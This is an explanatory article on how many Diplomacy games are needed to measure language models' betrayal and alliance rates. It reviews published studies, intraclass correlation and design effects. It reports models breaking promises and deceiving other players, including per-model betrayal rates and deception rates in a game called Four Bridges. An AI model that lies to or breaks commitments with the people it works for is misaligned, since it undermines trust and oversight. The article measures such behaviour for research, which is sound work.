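# How many games of Diplomacy are needed to measure betrayal and alliance by language models

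## Diplomacy, betrayal rates and statistical power

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest, set in Europe just before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer designed it in the 1950s and first sold it in 1959. It interests AI researchers because players must make agreements to get far, but the rules don't enforce them. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero reached human level by combining a small language model with a separate strategic planner. General-purpose language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now play whole games without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness for this, which is software that shows the board to a model, passes on its messages and turns its replies into orders.

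Accounts of these games tend to describe the models' character. When the media company Every launched *AI Diplomacy* in June 2025, it described OpenAI's o3 scheming against other models and Anthropic's Claude often choosing peace over victory. It wrote in the article's subtitle that the most successful models had "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". Such statements attribute a disposition to a model, meaning an average tendency to behave in some way across countries, opponents and repeated games. But observers only see how a model behaves in particular games. How many games are needed to infer a disposition from that behavior is a statistical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the specific claim.

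### The rules

The seven countries are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Each starts with three units (armies or fleets), except Russia, which has four. The map has 34 provinces called supply centres, each of which supports one unit. Twelve of them are neutral at the start. The first country to hold 18 centres wins, but the surviving countries may agree to a draw. Once the neutral centres are taken, a country can gain a centre only by taking it from another country.

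A game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. Each opens with negotiation, in which players may say anything to anyone, in private or in public. Players then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from a second unit. That unit often belongs to another country, which makes promises valuable. But a player who wants to win "must eventually stand alone", according to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023). A player who made very few promises could in principle win without breaking any, but players have strong reasons to break promises, so some betrayal is a normal part of the game.

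Hobbyists call Diplomacy with free conversation "full-press" and silent Diplomacy "no-press". Only full-press matters here, because players can't make promises in no-press. In Every's version, each model may send up to five messages per negotiation phase.

### Where chance enters

Diplomacy has no dice or cards. Renegade Game Studios describes the drawing of countries as the only element of chance, and Every says the game contains no luck. Both are right about the board, because the same orders from the same position always give the same result, but players may not choose the same orders each time.

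A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and normally draws each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The model may therefore answer the same question differently each time, even when the question is whether to keep a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models that it had publicly announced an action in a simple game, then asked for its real action five times per scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 92.7% of scenarios, GPT-5 in 61.4%, and Qwen3-30B in 22.2%. A single reply from Qwen3-30B is thus a poor guide to what it does even in the same scenario.

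Setting the temperature to zero does not fix this. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on programming tasks, repeating each set-up ten times. At temperature zero, one model running on the same software solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the same 500 tasks, depending on the repeat. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change which token the model picks. The runs usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and small differences then grew into different strategies.

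Those agents worked alone, but the seven models in a Diplomacy game read one another's messages, so an early difference between runs has more ways to spread. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that groups of interacting models also produced different conversations from run to run at temperature zero, and suggests that interaction can preserve or amplify small initial differences.

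Simultaneous orders add to the effect. Suppose Germany and Russia both send armies to the empty province of Silesia, Germany from Berlin and Russia from Warsaw. The armies block each other, so neither moves. If the Russian model had sampled "hold" instead, Germany would have an army on Warsaw's border, and the two countries would discuss it in their next negotiation. One early sampled order can therefore change which promises players make for the rest of the game. Duffy and colleagues found outcomes so variable that they always assigned the tested model to France to reduce the variance.

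### From a promise to a rate

Suppose that in spring 1902 a model playing Germany writes to Russia that its units will stay out of Silesia this turn, but then orders "A Ber–Sil", which sends the army in Berlin to Silesia. The researcher records this broken promise as one observation with the value 1. The value would be 0 if Germany had ordered no unit into Silesia. Because the coding depends on the order, Germany has still broken its promise if a Russian army blocks the move and Silesia stays empty.

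The betrayal rate is the number of broken promises divided by the number of promises. If Germany makes 40 promises in a game and breaks 14, its rate for that game is 35%. An attack on a neighbour to whom Germany promised nothing does not affect the rate, so a ruthless player who makes few promises can still have a low betrayal rate.

Duffy and colleagues, who define the rate in the same way, used two language models as judges to label promises and violations in the record. The first judge finds promises and sorts them by type. If it finds several, the researchers keep only the one it rates with the highest confidence. The second judge compares that promise with the next set of orders and looks for direct violations, indirect violations and failures to act. German support for an Austrian attack on Silesia might well count as an indirect violation. A promise in 1902 to help Russia in 1904 would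 not be tested, because the second judge checks only the orders that immediately follow the promise.

The denominator of a betrayal rate deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because many promises are ones the player has no reason to break. Suppose 20 of Germany's 40 promises were of this kind and all 14 breaches fell among the other 20. Germany then broke 35% of all its promises, but 70% of those it had any reason to break. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* by Shi and colleagues counts lies against the occasions on which the game allowed them, because a low rate of some kind of lie may reflect a lack of opportunity rather than restraint.

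A model's overall betrayal rate also depends on which types of promise it makes. In the Diplomacy games of Duffy and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 10.4% of its promises of neutrality and 65.8% of its promises of support. It could have lowered its overall rate by offering neutrality more often, without becoming any more reliable.

An alliance rate is the share of opportunities in which a model forms or keeps a cooperative agreement. The opportunities may be turns or pairs of countries. Seven countries make 21 pairs, and each country belongs to six. There is no settled way to score an alliance. Duffy and colleagues had each model rate its relationship with every other country after each negotiation round, on a five-point scale from Enemy to Ally, and reported averages. A researcher could instead call a pair allied when each rates the other an Ally. If Germany has two such partners in a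 turn, its alliance rate for that turn is two out of six, or 33%. A stricter measure would ignore the ratings and count two countries as allied only when their units support each other.

The betrayal rate from one game describes only that game. A model's disposition to betray corresponds to the rate it would show over an endless series of games. Nobody can observe such a series, so researchers can only estimate that rate.

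### Sampling error, with a coin

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes how to apply old tools for judging such an estimate to tests of language models. A coin-toss example is enough to explain these tools.

Suppose a coin lands heads in 13 of 20 tosses, or 65%. Another 20 tosses would probably give a different share, and the standard error measures how much such shares typically vary around the true value. For a share p from n independent tosses, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 10.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 44% to 86%. Over many experiments, about 95% of intervals built this way will contain the true value. The interval here contains 50%, so the coin may well be fair.

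A significance test calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided. In this case, that is about 26% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result significant only when that figure is below 5%, which with 20 tosses takes at least 15 heads or at least 15 tails.

Now suppose the coin lands heads 65% of the time. The chance that 20 tosses reach the 15-head mark is only about 25%. This chance is the experiment's statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size if it exists. About three in four such experiments would miss this fairly large bias, and a careless author might then report that the coin is fair. With 100 tosses the power rises to about 83%, just above the 80% that researchers commonly aim for. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many.

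Promises from the same game share a board, a set of opponents and a history, so 40 of them usually carry less information than 40 independent coin tosses.

### Three kinds of claim

The easiest claim to support is about a single model's rate, for example that it breaks about a third of its promises. The researcher only has to choose how wide an interval to accept. If "about a third" can mean anything between a fifth and a half, a modest number of games may be enough.

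Comparing two models takes more games than measuring one. Most public statements about treacherous or loyal models are comparisons, even when they name only one model. The claim that Claude is more loyal than o3, for example, is about the difference between two rates, and both rates carry error. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two separately tested models as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If the two standard errors are equal, the difference is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either rate alone. Restoring the original precision takes twice as many games per model, or four times as many in total as measuring one model. Fewer games are needed if both models face matched situations, because researchers can then compare them case by case and some of the shared variation cancels.

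One broken promise refutes the claim that a model never betrays, so a single game can be enough to reject it, provided that the judge labelled the message correctly. When Duffy and colleagues compared three runs of their judge on 50 messages, the raw agreement was 84%. A judge that sometimes errs will eventually report a betrayal that did not happen, so someone should read the message it flagged.

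It is almost impossible to show that a model never breaks its promises. A model that breaks one promise in 20 still has a 36% chance of keeping 20 independent promises in a row. A longer record of kept promises is stronger evidence, but only about the situation that produced it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the study on announced actions, put groups of five identical models through ten rounds of simple games, with a public announcement before each action. In a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, Claude Opus 4.6 kept its announcement in all 1,000 recorded decisions. In another, where one player must bear a cost or all of them lose, it broke 61.9% of its announcements. The first game alone would have provided strong but misleading evidence that the model always keeps its announcements.

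### A rate over which games?

A larger sample can't fix that error, because the problem is with the population, the full set of situations in which the author claims the rate holds. Miller treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Confidence intervals must be wider for the wider set, so two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider one.

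The population of Diplomacy games varies in at least four ways: the country a model plays, its opponents, its prompts and the length of the game. In their main benchmark, Duffy and colleagues had each model play France against six copies of one small model, with simple instructions, three rounds of negotiation per phase and a stop at the end of 1925. These were reasonable simplifications, and they list most of them as limitations. Prompts alone can change play a great deal. When the same team rewrote the instructions to encourage attack, the share of Mistral-Small's orders that left a unit in place fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. The rate at which it kept promises may also have changed.

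Game length can matter as much. *When Agents Lie*, by Shi and colleagues, includes a game in which diners split a restaurant bill. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. A study that stopped after one round would have reported a betrayal rate of 100%. A Diplomacy study that stops early could instead underestimate betrayal, because it may end before the allies have to turn on each other.

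Twenty more games as France against the same opponents would narrow the estimate for that matchup but wouldn't show how the model behaves as Turkey. Estimating the model's behavior in general requires varying the country, opponents, prompts and game length, and counting each as a further source of error.

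## How many games published studies have played

Claims about how language models behave in full-press Diplomacy tend to rest on 20 games per model or fewer. Duffy and colleagues based their published betrayal rates on eight games per model, and other researchers have drawn conclusions from one game. By comparison, Meta's team ran 40 games against people in 2022 only to measure how well a single program, Cicero, played.

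Whether a sample is large enough depends on the size of the effect and on how much results vary from game to game. Some published findings come from large enough samples, but others, including some of the most quotable, come from samples that are too small.

### Twenty games per model

Duffy and colleagues posted their study in August 2025 and presented it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026. Their main benchmark measures skill and used 20 games per model. In each game, the tested model plays France against six copies of one small model (Devstral-Small). The score is the number of years France survived plus the number of supply centres it held at the end, with a bonus for winning early. Years appear to be counted from 1900, judging by the published averages, so a France that reaches the end of 1925 with ten centres scores 35.

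Average scores ranged from 29.4 for Gemma 3 12B to 41.2 for o3. Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, came second with 40.6. The other countries continued to rate o3 well even when it had a large army, but this was much less true of Kimi-K2. The researchers suspected that good relations kept o3 from scoring higher, since a model may be less likely to take territory from its allies.

When the same benchmark was run without messages (no-press), o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 2% of the time). With messages, o3 led by only 0.65 points (p = 0.79). This seems to support the idea that negotiated obligations restrain o3.

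The data don't establish it, though. One gap is significant and the other isn't, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant. To test that difference, we can calculate each gap's standard error from its p-value. A p-value of 0.021 corresponds to a gap of 2.31 standard errors, so the standard error of the no-press gap was about 3.1 / 2.31 = 1.34 points. A p-value of 0.79 corresponds to 0.266 standard errors, so the standard error of the full-press gap was about 0.65 / 0.266 = 2.44 points.

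The two gaps differ by 2.45 points, with a standard error of √(1.34² + 2.44²) = 2.78, so the difference is 0.88 standard errors (p ≈ 0.38). The 95% interval for o3's lead with messages runs from about −4.1 to 5.4 points. That range includes 3.1, its lead without messages, so o3 may have had the same advantage in both versions of the game. It also includes a lead for Kimi-K2 of up to about 4.1 points.

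The table of scores gives 41.2 ± 3.1 for o3 and 40.6 ± 3.7 for Kimi-K2 without defining the ±. These are probably 95% intervals, because the same arithmetic then gives a standard error of 2.46 for the gap between the models, almost exactly the value recovered from the p-value. If they were standard deviations, the standard error would be about 1.1.

On that reading, 20 games are enough to place o3 above Qwen3-235B, which scored 35.4, and far above the weakest models. But they are too few to rank the top six models, which scored between 38.1 and 41.2, because no two of them differ significantly.

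The scores also have a correlation of 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The sample size for this correlation is 12, the number of models, regardless of how many games each one plays. The 95% interval is about 0.12 to 0.89.

Ten games per condition can be enough when the effect is very large. Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France with the team's most aggressive instructions, up from three of ten with the original ones. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.02.

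### Eight games per model for promises

The promise tracking used much less data, with only eight games for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average betrayal rate at 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 had the highest at 51.2%. Duffy and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and give no confidence intervals for the rates.

They also sorted the promises into four types. Defence mostly means non-aggression pacts, neutrality means staying out of a conflict, offence means attacking together, and support means backing another country's units. These are the betrayal rates for each type, with the type's share of the model's promises in brackets:

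| Promise type | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 18.9% (14.7%) | 49.3% (13.3%) | 28.7% (27.8%) | 34.1% (7.9%) |
| Neutrality | 10.4% (41.8%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) |
| Offence | 59.8% (25.2%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 62.3% (25.6%) |
| Support | 65.8% (18.3%) | 71.8% (8.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) | 74.4% (17.7%) |

The 16-point gap in betrayal rate between Gemini and Kimi-K2 is statistically significant if the standard deviation between single games is below about 15 points for both models. If both have a standard deviation of s points, then with eight games each, the standard error of the gap is s × √(1/8 + 1/8), or s/2. For so small a sample, a gap has to exceed about 2.14 standard errors to be significant, which is 1.07s.

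That test is too lenient, because Gemini and Kimi-K2 are the extremes of four models, and the extremes of any group will differ somewhat by chance. Tukey's range test, which allows for this, lowers the limit to about 12 points. If each game contained 40 independent promises, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 points, and real differences between games would add to that. The gap may well be genuine, but the margin is small.

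Duffy and colleagues plotted the rates game by game and noted that Kimi-K2's were the most tightly grouped, but did not report a standard deviation. They link to a public repository of results, so somebody could probably calculate one. The figures by type imply overall rates of about 44% for Qwen3 and 46% for Mistral-Small, and eight games are too few to realistically rank those two.

The kinds of promises Gemini and Kimi-K2 made account for between 3 and 6 percentage points of the gap between them. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were for joint attacks, which all four models broke often. If Kimi-K2 had made Gemini's mix of promises and still broken each type as often as it did, its overall rate would have been 48.4%. If Gemini had made Kimi-K2's mix, its rate would have risen from 34.2% to 39.8%. (The 34.2% is slightly below the reported 35.2%, perhaps because the reported average gives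 every game equal weight.)

Most of the rest comes from promises to leave others alone. Kimi-K2 broke 49.3% of its defence promises and Gemini broke 18.9%, and the gap for neutrality is similar. The two models are within 6 percentage points of each other on offence and support. So it would be more accurate to call Kimi-K2 less reliable about non-aggression than to call it more treacherous in general.

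Individual figures in the table can be very imprecise. Only 5.4% of Mistral-Small's promises concerned joint attacks. At 40 promises per game, that would be about 17 promises across all eight games. The 78.1% betrayal rate for these promises would then have a standard error of 10 points, even if the promises were independent.

High betrayal rates for support may also reflect mistakes in writing orders. The judge counts a failure to act as a broken promise, and the benchmarked models wrote illegal orders 6% to 14% of the time. When a model repeatedly gives an illegal order, the harness replaces it with a hold, so the judge could count a model as betraying an ally when it tried to give the promised support but wrote the order incorrectly.

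Then there is the judge itself. Its three runs agreed on 84% of messages, which Duffy and colleagues translate into a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Solving for chance agreement gives 68%. With a yes-or-no label, chance agreement is that high when about 80% of the answers are the same, so much of the 84% agreement would be expected by chance. All three runs also used the same model, GPT-4o, at different temperatures. Comparing them tests whether the judge is consistent, but a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time, and playing more games would not reveal it.

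### One game per condition

In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked their judge by labelling 5% of the messages by hand. Their labels agreed with the judge's on 91% to 100% of those messages, depending on the measure. The study's main limitation is the number of games.

*SPIN-Bench* is a set of planning and social tasks that includes Diplomacy. In each game, two to five models played the seven countries, so some models played several at once. For each line-up, the researchers ran one game with negotiation and one without. When o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, played Russia in the four-model line-up, it finished with 17 supply centres without negotiation and 10 with it. The researchers concluded that intense social interaction can disrupt the planning of an otherwise capable model.

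A single pair of games can't show whether negotiation made a difference, because o1 might also finish with 17 centres in one game and 10 in another under identical conditions. The four line-ups together are more informative. With negotiation, o1's centres fell from 27 to 15, from 20 to 10, from 17 to 10 and from 15 to 4. If negotiation made no difference, all four results would move in the same direction about one time in eight. The pattern is suggestive, but a test that only counts rises and falls can't reach the 5% significance level with four pairs.

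The measures of negotiation style come from even fewer games. Yao and colleagues had six models play the seven countries for up to 20 game years, apparently in a single game, and used a judge model to label 1,864 messages. Other players accepted 67% of o1's proposals and 37% of GPT-4o's. o1 also sent about nine peaceful messages for every one that provoked conflict, while Claude 3.5 Haiku sent slightly more provocative messages than peaceful ones.

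The number of messages is large, but each model played only one country, or in one case two, so the data can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position. The results might look the same if o1 had a quiet corner of the map and Haiku had three hostile neighbours. Duffy and colleagues have a similar problem. They describe Kimi-K2 as ruthless towards weak opponents and submissive towards strong ones, but illustrate this with two episodes.

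### Larger totals

Some studies report much larger numbers. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, collected 6,400 records of full-press games. They trained Qwen3-235B to play by rewarding it for good results, then searched the records for habits that changed during training. The records come from two training runs of 25 steps each, with eight groups of 16 games at each step. All 16 games in a group used the same random seed for the other players.

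Thousands of games are enough to describe what changed within one of these runs. But any claim about what such training generally does to a model rests on a sample of two runs, and only one of them improved.

The study tested whether training had changed how often the player proposed pacts with countries it was secretly planning to attack, a hypothesis about betrayal generated by a language model that had summarised the records. To test such hypotheses, the researchers showed judge models two short extracts and asked which came from later in training, with and without telling them the hypothesis. Telling them this one did not significantly improve their accuracy (p = 0.653). The extracts may have been too short to reveal a secret plan, so this result is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

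Yan and colleagues also ran a small experiment with an untrained model playing France. When they added ten of the discovered habits to its instructions, its average score rose from 38.20 ± 2.24 to 43.65 ± 8.06. They describe ten games per condition and report a significant difference (t = 2.91, p = 0.006).

Those numbers are inconsistent. If the ± values are standard deviations, ten games per condition give t = 2.06 and a p-value just above 0.05. The reported t matches 20 games per condition. Either the experiment used twice as many games as described or the result narrowly misses significance.

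*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) used a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing all seven states. Before each set of orders, one state, Han, reflected on a text such as a tarot reading or a passage from the I Ching, a Chinese divination manual. Chan ran 61 games, with 10 or 11 in each of six conditions.

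The winners differed a good deal between conditions. The state of Qin won five of the ten tarot games and none of the ten with full I Ching readings, while Yan won seven of the eleven control games. Chan tested the difference in winners across the four main conditions by repeatedly shuffling the games between them, and calculated a p-value of about 0.001.

The shuffling treats the games as independent, but they weren't, because all seven players carried lessons from one game to the next. Each condition was a single sequence of games. If Yan happened to win the first game, the players' memories of that win could have influenced the next ten. Chan attributes the results largely to accumulated memory and interaction between the players. A sequence like this may be closer to one observation than to ten, so showing that the texts mattered would take several sequences per condition.

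Visible cooperation can also be rare. In the study's 11 control games, Han issued 228 orders, of which about nine (3.9%) supported another state. An alliance rate based on so few orders would be very imprecise and of little use for comparing conditions.

Researchers who study human players have far more games. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,000 games between people on the website webDiplomacy. They found that players who used tactics such as building rapport or sharing information tended to gain more supply centres. The correlations were modest, between 0.13 and 0.24, but easy to detect with so much data.

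The language models in that study played no full games. For 1,000 negotiation phases drawn from the human games, three models each wrote a reply to a player's last message. This is an efficient way to compare how models and people negotiate, but it can't measure betrayal because no orders follow the reply.

Studies of no-press games, which are played without negotiation, can't measure betrayal either, however many games they use. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) draws on 33,279 no-press games between humans. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *DipLLM* that their language model beats Cicero at no-press with 1.5% of Cicero's training data.

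### Which claims came with intervals

| Study | Date | What varied | Games | Claim | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues, skill | August 2025 | Model | 20 per model | Larger models score higher | ± values, probably 95% intervals |
| Duffy and colleagues, o3 and Kimi-K2 | August 2025 | Messages allowed or not | 20 per model in each version | o3 is clearly ahead only without messages | A p-value for each gap, none for the contrast |
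| Duffy and colleagues, promises | August 2025 | Model | 8 per model | Betrayal rates range from 35.2% to 51.2% | None for the rates |
| Yao and colleagues, results | 2025 | Negotiation allowed or not | 1 per condition | Negotiation disrupts o1's planning | None |
| Yao and colleagues, style | 2025 | Model | Apparently 1 in total | o1 is the most peaceful negotiator | None |
| Li and colleagues, models | December 2025 | Model | No full games; 1,000 phases | Models and people use different tactics | Resampling of the phases |
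| Yan and colleagues, training | February 2026 | Stage of training | 3,200 per training run | Certain habits change with training | p-values |
| Yan and colleagues, instructions | February 2026 | Instructions | 10 per condition, as described | Added habits raise the score by 14.2% | ± values and a p-value |
| Chan | June 2026 | Text given to one player | 10 or 11 per condition | Different texts lead to different winners | p-values that treat games as independent |

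Duffy and colleagues give 95% intervals for how aggressive the models' messages were over 20 games, and for how often attempts at persuasion succeeded in one replayed position. They give none for the betrayal rates, which are the figures a journalist would be most likely to quote as evidence of treachery.

*Four Bridges* (2026) reports such figures with 95% intervals, but for a different game, in which some players have information about a deadly room and can warn the others or deceive them. GPT-5.6 Terra was deceptive in 6% of runs (interval 2% to 17%). Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 were deceptive in every run, with a lower bound of 93%. The intervals correspond to about 50 runs per model. That is enough to show that Terra behaved differently from the other three in this game, but another model with the same observed rate of 6% could have a true rate several times higher or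 lower than Terra's.

Each run in *Four Bridges* receives a single label, so runs can be counted like coin tosses, unlike the promises in a Diplomacy game.

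## Why promises made in one game are not separate observations

Suppose a model plays France in eight games, makes 50 promises in each and breaks 160 of the 400, a betrayal rate of 40%. If the promises were independent, like coin tosses, the standard error would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 35% to 45%.

That interval is probably much too narrow. When a model breaks one promise in a game, it is likely to break others in the same game for the same reasons. Even a modest correlation of this kind would widen the interval to 26–54%, so data from the eight games couldn't distinguish a model that breaks three promises in ten from one that breaks half.

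### Why promises in a game are correlated

All the promises in a game depend on the same board. If Germany collapses in 1903, France has an open frontier and little need of allies for years, so it has good reasons to break its promises. If England and Germany attack France together, France badly needs allies. The position also affects which promises France makes. Models tend to break promises of support more often than promises of neutrality, and Duffy and colleagues found that they also betrayed immediate neighbours more often than other countries. A game with many joint attacks with neighbours will therefore tend to have a high betrayal rate, even if the model treats each type of promise the same way in every game.

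Memory also makes promises in the same game depend on one another. A language model has no memory between calls, so the harness has to supply one. In the harness of Duffy and colleagues, each model writes a private diary entry after negotiating, recording what the players agreed, how it rates each country and whether it intends to make the moves it has agreed to. Recent entries then appear in later prompts. If the entry for spring 1902 describes Italy as an easy target, the model will read that description before its next negotiation and may well repeat it. The standard prompt also lists earlier orders. The researchers noticed that these influenced new orders, and more of Devstral-Small's orders succeeded when they left the list out.

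Some experimental evidence suggests that a shared history changes later behavior. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of one model spend 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. The copies differed only in a short private briefing. Before and after the discussion, they answered an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers shifted more than those of copies that had the same briefings but no discussion. The extra shift was small, about 0.18 points per personality trait, but it was almost the same size in a second scenario. Copies that wrote the same amount without a partner shifted about three quarters as much. Much of the effect may therefore come from the accumulated text, and text also accumulates in a Diplomacy diary.

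When players retaliate, one betrayal affects the rest of the game. Suppose Germany breaks a promise to Russia in 1902 and Russia attacks in return. Germany moves its armies east and can no longer give Austria the support it promised. Austria may then retaliate too. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) counts each game as an independent observation when the agents start it without memory, but counts each run as one observation when the games in it affect one another. By the same reasoning, the turns of a Diplomacy game are not independent, because each one depends on what happened before.

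A single decision can also break several promises at once. In one game that Duffy and colleagues describe, Kimi-K2 played France and demanded that Italy withdraw two armies. Italy complied, but France invaded anyway in spring 1908, moving an army from Tuscany to Rome. Suppose France had also promised to stay neutral in Italy's war with Austria and to support an Italian fleet that turn. The invasion might have broken all of these promises, and a simple count would record several betrayals for one decision. Counting only one promise when the judge finds several, as Duffy and colleagues did, reduces this problem but does not address correlation between turns.

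Promises can also be negatively correlated. A unit can carry out only one order per turn, so if France promises the same army's support to both Italy and Germany, it must break one promise to keep the other. But the causes of positive correlation are probably much stronger.

### Intraclass correlation

To measure the correlation, imagine that each game has its own underlying betrayal rate, which depends on the board, the diaries and the other players' behavior. The model's overall rate p is the average of these rates over an endless series of games. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between games. For a promise that a model either keeps or breaks, the total variance is p(1 − p), so

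ρ = τ² / [p(1 − p)]

where τ is the standard deviation of the underlying rates. If every game has the same underlying rate, ρ is 0. If a model breaks all of its promises in some games and none in the others, ρ is 1.

Even a ρ of 0.1 allows games to differ a good deal. With an overall rate of 40%, τ = √(0.1 × 0.24), or 15.5 points, so about two thirds of games would have underlying rates between 25% and 55%. ρ is also the ordinary correlation between two promises picked at random from the same game. The chance that the model broke the second promise is 46% if it broke the first and 36% if it kept the first.

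### How much 400 promises are worth

The effect on the standard error follows from a short calculation, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) sets out for repeated answers from one model. Score each promise 1 if the model breaks it and 0 if it keeps it. The number of broken promises in a game is the sum of m such scores, and the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances. There are m variances, each equal to p(1 − p). There are m(m − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of promises, and each equals ρp(1 − p). Therefore

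variance of the number broken = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the number of promises by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent promises that would give an equally precise estimate.

With 50 promises per game and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. It is this large because 50 promises form 2,450 ordered pairs. Each pair's covariance is only a tenth of the variance of one promise, but the covariances add up to 4.9 times the sum of the variances.

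The 400 promises are then equivalent to 400 / 5.9, or about 68 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.4 to about 6 points. The interval widens further because researchers have to estimate the spread between games from only eight of them. To allow for this, statisticians replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.36, the value from the t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of games. The 95% interval is therefore 40% plus or minus 14 points.

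Both m = 50 and ρ = 0.1 are assumptions. Duffy and colleagues do not report how many promises they tracked per game. If they kept one per turn, a game that ran from 1901 to the end of 1925 would supply at most 50. The value of ρ matters more, as this table for eight games of 50 promises and a 40% betrayal rate shows:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of promises | Standard error | 95% interval |
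|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 | 2.4 points | ±6 points |
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 202 | 3.4 points | ±8 points |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 116 | 4.5 points | ±11 points |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 68 | 6.0 points | ±14 points |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 37 | 8.0 points | ±19 points |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 25 | 9.7 points | ±23 points |

(The first row gives ±6 points instead of the ±5 in the opening example because it uses the multiplier for eight games.)

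The effective number of promises is a little lower when games contain unequal numbers of them. If four games have 20 promises each and four have 80, the total is still 400, but most promises come from the larger games. The m in the formula should then be the average, across promises, of the number of promises in the same game, which is 68. The design effect rises to 7.7 and the effective number of promises falls to 52.

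### Why counting more promises soon stops helping

Tracking every promise in each game only partly makes up for a small number of games. If a game contains m promises and the correlation between them is ρ, they are equivalent to m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent promises, which approaches 1/ρ as m grows. With ρ = 0.1, ten promises are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, 50 to 8.5 and 200 to 9.6, and the limit is ten. Eight games can therefore never provide the equivalent of more than 80 independent promises, however carefully the judge reads the messages.

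*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found an extreme example of correlated observations when it had language models rate the same items repeatedly. For the model with the most correlated ratings, ten ratings of an item were equivalent to 1.116 independent ratings, and twenty were equivalent to 1.123. No number of further ratings could raise this above 1.130.

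The ceiling is less strict for longer games. The formula uses a single ρ for all pairs of promises, but a promise in 1902 is probably more strongly correlated with one in 1903 than with one in 1920. If correlation fades with time, extending a game adds more information than recording extra promises from turns already played. A new game would still usually add more than a longer one, because its promises share no history with the old ones.

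### Estimating ρ from the spread between games

Researchers don't need to guess ρ if they have the betrayal rate for each game. With m promises per game, the variance of those rates is

variance = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

The ρ in the brackets represents real differences between games, and (1 − ρ)/m represents chance variation within them. If V is the observed variance divided by p(1 − p), rearranging gives

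ρ = (mV − 1) / (m − 1)

Suppose the model in the example made 50 promises in each of the eight games and broke 9, 12, 15, 18, 20, 24, 28 and 34 of them. The rates range from 18% to 68%, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 16.7 points. If the promises were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 7 points. The variance is 0.028, so V = 0.028 / 0.24 = 0.117 and ρ = (50 × 0.117 − 1) / 49, or about 0.1.

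*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses the same comparison to check whether five models vote independently. The variance of their vote counts was 1.17, compared with the 0.378 expected if the votes were independent, which gives a design effect of 3.1 and a ρ of about 0.52. The paper attributes the design effect to Leslie Kish (1965).

Eight games give only a rough estimate of ρ. If the per-game rates are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation in the example runs from about 11 to 34 points, which corresponds to values of ρ from 0.03 to 0.47. A researcher can therefore estimate ρ from a small study, but should not treat that estimate as exact when planning a large one.

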